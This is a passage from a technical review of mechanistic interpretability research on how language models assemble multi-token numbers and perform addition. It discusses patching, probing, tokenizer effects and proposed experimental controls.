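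In GPT-J, Kantamneni and Tegmark found that attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, move the two numbers to the last token. The MLPs of layers 14 to 18 combine them into a representation of the sum, and later layers turn that representation into an answer.

In *Disentangling Mathematical Reasoning in LLMs*, Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2026) followed the numbers through GPT-NeoX-20B by applying the logit lens to the vector at the end of the prompt after each of the model's 44 attention layers. In their larger sums, the first number ranked above every other token after at least one attention layer in 49% of prompts, and the second number did in 45%. In 64% of cases, only one of the two ever ranked first. If that is a share of all prompts, both ranked first at some point in about 15%, and neither did in about 21%.

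The researchers suggest that the model treats one number as an explicit input and holds the other in a less visible form. The lens may also miss many numbers, because it detects only information in the form of a next-token prediction. The researchers also swapped attention outputs between prompts that differ in one number, such as 78 + 62 and 78 + 93. The results suggest that layers 12 to 19 bring in the inputs, well before the correct answer appears at about layers 35 to 40.

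The lens would be harder to use on numbers that are split into several tokens. GPT-NeoX has no token for 48317, so the lens could at best show the number's pieces, even if the model had merged them.

### A prediction for a split number

Llama 3 8B splits the long numbers in the prompts "48317 + 1 =" and "48917 + 1 =" into 483|17 and 489|17, so the prompts differ only in their first token. The answers are 483|18 and 489|18, so the first answer token shows which number the model used. A researcher could swap the residual stream between the prompts at one position, one layer at a time. No published study appears to have done this, so the following table gives predicted results. The predictions assume that the tokens of a number merge about as early as those of a two-token word do in Llama 2 7B, and that information leaves a split number at about the same depth as it leaves a single-token number.

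| Position exchanged | If the chunks merge and the model uses the result | If the model reads each chunk separately |
|---|---|---|
| 483 or 489 | Changes the answer only before about layer 2 | Changes the answer until about layer 15 |
| 17 | Changes the answer from about layer 2 to layer 15 | Has no effect |
| Equals sign | Changes the answer after about layer 15 | Changes the answer after about layer 15 |

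If the chunks merge, the effect should move from the number's first token to its last within a few layers. A researcher could mistake this for the start of addition. In single-token studies, information about a number normally appears at another position because the model is about to use it in the calculation. Here it would appear at the last token only because the number has two tokens. The layer where this happens would not reveal the mistake either, because the six addition heads that Nikankin and colleagues list for Llama 3 8B include one in layer 2 and two in layer 5.

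The causal mask rules out this interpretation for these two prompts. The plus sign and the 1 come after the token 17, so the model cannot use them at that position and cannot be adding the 1 there. But in "1 + 48317 =", both come before 17. Attention at 17 could then bring in information from 483, the 1 or both, and the model could begin adding at the same position where it assembles the number. A study that averages a head's effect over all positions would not show whether the effect occurred at 17 or later, even for the original prompts.

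Zhu, Dai and Sui found some support for the separate outcome when they patched single digits in Mistral 7B, but Llama 3 may handle chunks differently.

These prompts are also a poor test of addition, because the first answer token matches the number's first token, and the model can copy 483 once it has determined that there is no carry. A better pair would be 48399 + 1 and 48999 + 1, with answers 484|00 and 490|00. The model then has to add a carry to the first token, so the effect would follow information the model uses in a calculation.

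### Different lengths, place values and answer tokens

Patching requires each position in one prompt to have a counterpart in the other. Llama 3 receives 999 as one token and 1000 as two, so between "999 + 1 =" and "1000 + 1 =", everything after the number is shifted by one position and the extra token has no counterpart. GPT-2 can split even neighbouring numbers differently, such as 22|50 and 225|1, so exchanging the vectors at the first token would swap a two-digit chunk with a three-digit one.

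Experiments on arithmetic in language models can depend heavily on fixed token positions. In *Mechanistic Interpretability of Structure-Aware Numerical Reasoning in LLaMA 3.1-8B*, Chowdhury, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave the model 29 numbers separated by commas. The differences between neighbouring numbers began to repeat partway through, and the model had to find the right earlier difference and add it to the last number. The researchers located that difference at token 27 and the last number at token 57. These positions were the same in every sequence because each number was a single token. A number above 999 would have taken more than one token and shifted the position of every token after it.

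Patching a chunk's vector can fail to reveal differences in place value. Suppose a researcher copies the vector at 483 from "483172 + 1 =", where the chunk stands for 483,000, into "48317 + 1 =", where it stands for 48,300. The causal mask blocks information from later tokens, so the two vectors are identical in every layer and the copy cannot change anything.

A carry can also move the boundaries between chunks in the answer. Llama 3 splits 99999 into 999|99, but adding 1 gives 100|000. The last chunk now includes the hundreds digit as well as the tens and units.

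Patching usually measures the probability of one answer token, but the answer to a longer sum has several. In 48317 + 1, changing the chunk 17 could leave the first answer token at 483 and affect only the next one. To detect this, a researcher has to let the model write 483 and then measure the probability of 18. The probability of the whole answer is

P(483|18) = P(483) × P(18 after 483)

but a change in this product does not show which step caused it. The steps may also use different parts of the model, as the separate circuits for hundreds and tens in Gemma 2 9B suggest. Stolfo and colleagues ran into the problem with the original LLaMA 7B, which has one token per digit. They limited its answers to a single digit because they could not easily compare the probabilities of longer ones. Only 55 additions of two whole numbers have a one-digit answer, even if 3 + 4 and 4 + 3 count separately.

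Probing has a different problem from patching, because a probe can read digits at positions where the model doesn't use them. Merin added a sentence with an irrelevant number to word problems and varied the number's last digit. Using Ouro 1.4B's activations at the end of the prompt, a probe identified that digit between 78% and 97% of the time, against 10% by chance. When a colour word in the added sentence varied instead, the probe identified it at least 99% of the time. A probe that finds 483 at the equals sign therefore doesn't show that the model is adding there. Even a successful probe for the sum may be detecting the two inputs, because together they determine the sum.

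### Which numbers the studies admit

Using only single-token numbers avoids most of these difficulties. The table lists the numbers that five studies allowed in their main experiments.

| Study | Numbers in the input | Answers | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stolfo and colleagues | 1 to 300 | 1 to 300 | GPT-J splits larger numbers |
| Nikankin and colleagues | 0 to 300 | Non-negative, within a limit of 1,000 for Llama 3 and 520 for GPT-J and Pythia | Inputs and answers each fit in one token |
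| Kantamneni and Tegmark | 0 to 99 | 0 to 198 | Answers fit in one token in all three models |
| Baeumel and colleagues (2026) | Up to 520 | Up to 520 | Both models have a token for each number |
| Chowdhury and colleagues | 0 to 999 | 0 to 999 | Fewer tokens make the analysis easier |

Kantamneni and Tegmark give single-token limits of 361 for GPT-J, 557 for Pythia 6.9B and 999 for Llama 3.1 8B, and chose such numbers "for simplicity". Their GPT-J limit applies to numbers with a space in front, which may be why it is lower than the 520 that Nikankin and colleagues give. In their patching experiments, both groups also left out sums that the model got wrong.

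The main benefit of single-token numbers is that the whole number is present at one position before the first layer. Nikankin and colleagues tested whether information from other tokens also reached that position. For each of the three heads that carry the numbers and the operator, they blocked all earlier attention into the position the head reads from. This did not affect the circuit's performance, so each head must have been copying information that came only from the token at that position. When information about a number then moves to the equals sign, it cannot be moving there to combine the number's tokens.

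A single-token number still goes through an early stage of processing, but the model can complete this stage without information from other positions. Patching shows that the first MLP matters at the positions of the input numbers. Nikankin and colleagues found neurons in it that respond to numbers near 17 or 170, to numbers above 100, or to numbers that end in 8. Kantamneni and Tegmark found that their helix fit the model's representations of numbers much better after the first layer than before it.

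The restriction also simplifies the measurements, because all prompts have the same length and one probability describes the whole answer. A probe can treat each possible answer as a separate category, as Nikankin and colleagues did with 1,000 categories for Llama 3.

### What the restriction leaves out

The limit on answers changes the mix of problems, especially in multiplication. Two numbers from 0 to 300 always have a sum below 1,000, but only about 6% of pairs have a product below 1,000. At least one number in those pairs must be 31 or less, because 32 × 32 is 1,024. Nikankin and colleagues' multiplication circuit therefore covers a much narrower set of problems than their addition circuit.

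Results for short numbers may not extend to slightly longer ones. Kantamneni and Tegmark found that values along GPT-J's main direction for number size jump sharply at 100, which suggests that the model represents three-digit numbers differently. They studied sums of numbers below 100, so their results were limited by the size of the numbers as well as by the restriction to one token.

Models with one token per digit are almost impossible to study under the restriction to single-token numbers, because even 10 takes two tokens. Nikankin and colleagues acknowledge that their conclusions may not hold for these models. They argue that people's written methods for arithmetic depend on separating a number into digits, which a one-digit tokenizer does in advance.

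Single-token sums also leave out an operation that models need for longer numbers. Suppose a model with three-digit chunks adds 317,256 and 460,812. The last two chunks add up to 1,068, so the model must write 068 and carry 1 to the next chunk. For numbers whose chunks line up in this way, each chunk of the answer is

answer chunk = remainder of (chunk₁ + chunk₂ + carry) after division by 1,000

None of the sums in the table's studies has to wrap around like this, because all their answers are below 1,000.

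*Convergent Evolution* suggests that this operation affects how a model learns to represent numbers. In its comparison on six-digit addition, the small model with three-digit chunks learned periodic codes, while the one with whole-number tokens did not. The paper attributes this to the chunked model having to calculate remainders after division by 1,000 for nearly every token it writes, which favours codes with periods that divide 1,000 (2³ × 5³). Adding whole-number tokens doesn't require these remainders, so it doesn't favour periodic codes in the same way.

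The rarity of most whole-number tokens in training could also explain the difference, but a further experiment makes this less likely to be the full explanation. In it, models trained on sums of numbers from 0 to 999 whose answers also stayed below 1,000, so there were only a thousand number tokens. The models went through the about 500,000 different sums roughly a thousand times but still did not reliably learn decimal remainders. The codes they formed depended on the training method and the random starting weights, and with one of the two sets of starting weights, neither method produced a model that generalized to new sums.

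Wrapping around does not seem to be enough on its own either. Models trained on six-digit sums in base 15 learned remainders for 3, 5 and 15. A model trained in base 16 also had to wrap around, but it learned neither regular waves with useful periods nor remainders that a probe could read. *Convergent Evolution* suggests that the codes form more easily when the base has factors that share no divisor other than 1, such as 3 and 5. This would explain the results for bases 10, 15 and 16, but three bases are limited evidence for the rule.

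These experiments changed the tokenizer during training, whereas the single-token restriction only limits which numbers researchers give to a finished model. Giving Llama 3 a single-token number such as 375 doesn't remove the circles it learned during training. Models can also learn these circles from ordinary text without any long sums. In another experiment, models trained on web text still learned decimal remainders to some extent when no number could interact with any other. The restriction therefore affects research on pretrained models less directly, because researchers may find a periodic code but test it only on sums that never need wrap-around, where the code would be most useful.

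### One token for every number

Another way to avoid assembly is to build a model in which every number is one token. Kreitner, Hager and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Numeracy in Language Models through Single-token Number Encodings*, did this with a method called BitTokens. It uses the 64-bit format in which computers commonly store decimal numbers:

value = (−1)^s × (1 + fraction) × 2^(E − 1023)

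One bit of the number gives its sign, 11 give the exponent and 52 give the fraction. For example, 48,317,256 is about 1.44 × 2²⁵. The vector that enters the model has a separate entry for each of these bits, and also includes the bits of the number's reciprocal, which help with division. When the model writes a number, a separate output layer predicts all the bits at once.

The researchers trained small GPT-2-style models on text and on number tasks with up to 15 significant digits. With BitTokens, a model trained on several tasks together was nearly perfect at comparing, adding, subtracting, multiplying and dividing numbers. Models that received numbers as single digits were less accurate overall, and those that received three-digit chunks were less accurate still.

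Putting a number in one token was not enough to make all arithmetic accurate. An earlier method, FoNE, also gives each number one token but encodes it as waves of different lengths, each of which represents the number as an angle on a circle. Addition is easy with this code because adding two numbers corresponds to adding their angles. Models using FoNE learned to add but had trouble with multiplication and division. Kreitner and colleagues argue that a model has to convert such a code back into digits before it can multiply. The advantage of BitTokens therefore comes partly from its binary code, so comparing it with ordinary tokens does not measure how much accuracy models lose by having to combine a number's tokens.

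Models with ordinary tokens were better than models with BitTokens at calculating the mean of several numbers. Kreitner and colleagues attribute this to the extra computation a model can do as it writes each digit, whereas a model with BitTokens has to produce the whole answer in one step, as a single token. Standard deviations and powers were difficult for models with any of the encodings. The researchers have not yet tried BitTokens in a large language model.

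Using BitTokens would make arithmetic easier to locate, as restricting inputs to single-token numbers does, but without the limit to small numbers. Both inputs would be complete before the first layer, so any information moving between them would serve the calculation or some other part of the task. The model would still have to align the numbers. To add 48,317,256 (about 1.44 × 2²⁵) and 317,256 (about 1.21 × 2¹⁸), it would have to allow for the difference of seven between the exponents. Kreitner and colleagues tested the models' answers but did not examine where the calculation takes place. A circuit found in such a model might also help little in understanding Llama 3, which has to assemble its numbers and was not trained on this binary code.

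### Controls that could separate assembly from calculation

For models with ordinary tokens, researchers would need prompts whose numbers have the same token boundaries. In Llama 3, any two five-digit numbers meet this condition, such as 48317 and 48917. Zhu, Dai and Sui used matched boundaries in their digit exchanges. Busigin and Pinter's experiments on words went further by comparing successful and failed merges that shared a token. Their control with ordinary word pairs has no obvious equivalent for numbers, but "483, 17" could serve as a rough one because it has the same two chunks as 48317, but as separate numbers.

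A copying task, in which the model only has to repeat 48317 from a sentence, would show how much of an effect has nothing to do with addition. If information about 483 moved to 17 in the same layers as in "48317 + 1 =", the movement could not be a step that only addition requires. If the movement appeared only in the sum, that would not prove it was specific to addition, because a model can copy a number one token at a time without combining the tokens. Questions about the number's size, such as whether it is greater than 48500, would also help because they require more than copying but no addition.

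Stolfo and colleagues tested GPT-J on a copying task, giving it sentences such as "Paul has 5 apples and 8 pens" and asking how many of one item Paul had. The later MLPs at the last token accounted for 8.7% of the total MLP effect in this task, compared with 40.2% in arithmetic. In layer 19, only 22% to 23% of the 400 most important neurons were the same in both tasks, although about 10% would overlap by chance. Those MLPs therefore do more than produce a number. Since every number was one token, the comparison does not show how the model combines several tokens into one number.

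Without a control for copying, researchers can mistake copied input for a calculated value. Merin used two-step problems in which the model needs one small sum to work out another, and replaced only the part of a vector that seemed to represent the intermediate result. This changed the final answer in 28% to 35% of cases, but in only 1% to 3% after Merin removed the directions that encoded a digit copied from the question, so most of the apparent effect had come from the copied digit. Similarly, a direction that seems to represent the value of 48317 could mostly encode the digits of its last chunk.

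Researchers could also exchange the vectors at all of a number's positions together, in this example 483 and 17, one layer at a time. Whether the chunks merge or stay separate, this should change the answer until the model has copied the information to later positions. The layer at which the effect disappears would show when that has happened. Comparing this effect with that of exchanging each position alone would show whether the model had combined the chunks by then. If exchanging 17 alone changed the answer as much as exchanging both, the last token would contain everything the model used.

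No published patching study of arithmetic appears to have done this with the tokens of one split number. Merin used a similar method on the two-step problems, exchanging the vectors in every layer at all five positions between the intermediate equation and the token before the answer. If these positions had carried the intermediate result, the exchange should have produced a different, predictable answer. It did so in at most 0.3% of cases, compared with 88% to 90% for an exchange at one of the input digits. Yet a standard probe at the end of the prompt had read the intermediate result correctly up to 58% of the time. A different comparison produced the other problem's answer in 8% of cases, so Merin does not rule out that these positions carry some information about the answer.

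Changing one digit at a time would show whether all parts of a number take the same route. For example, 48317 could be compared with 98317, 48917 and 48312. If the effects of all three changes were present at the last token, but the model later used only the change from 7 to 2 from that token, then it would have combined the tokens without using the combination for the sum. Merin changed single digits to find traces of them at later positions, and Zhu, Dai and Sui exchanged one digit position at a time. Neither study combined this with the other controls to follow a multi-digit chunk from its own token to the answer.

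The attention test that Nikankin and colleagues used on single-token numbers would be especially informative for a split number. A researcher could block attention from the token 17 to 483 but let the equals sign attend to both. If the model still answered 48318, it would not need to move information about 483 to the number's last token. Wrong leading digits would suggest that the model reads the first chunk from the last token, while the right digits with the wrong length would suggest that it mainly uses the last token to work out each chunk's place value.
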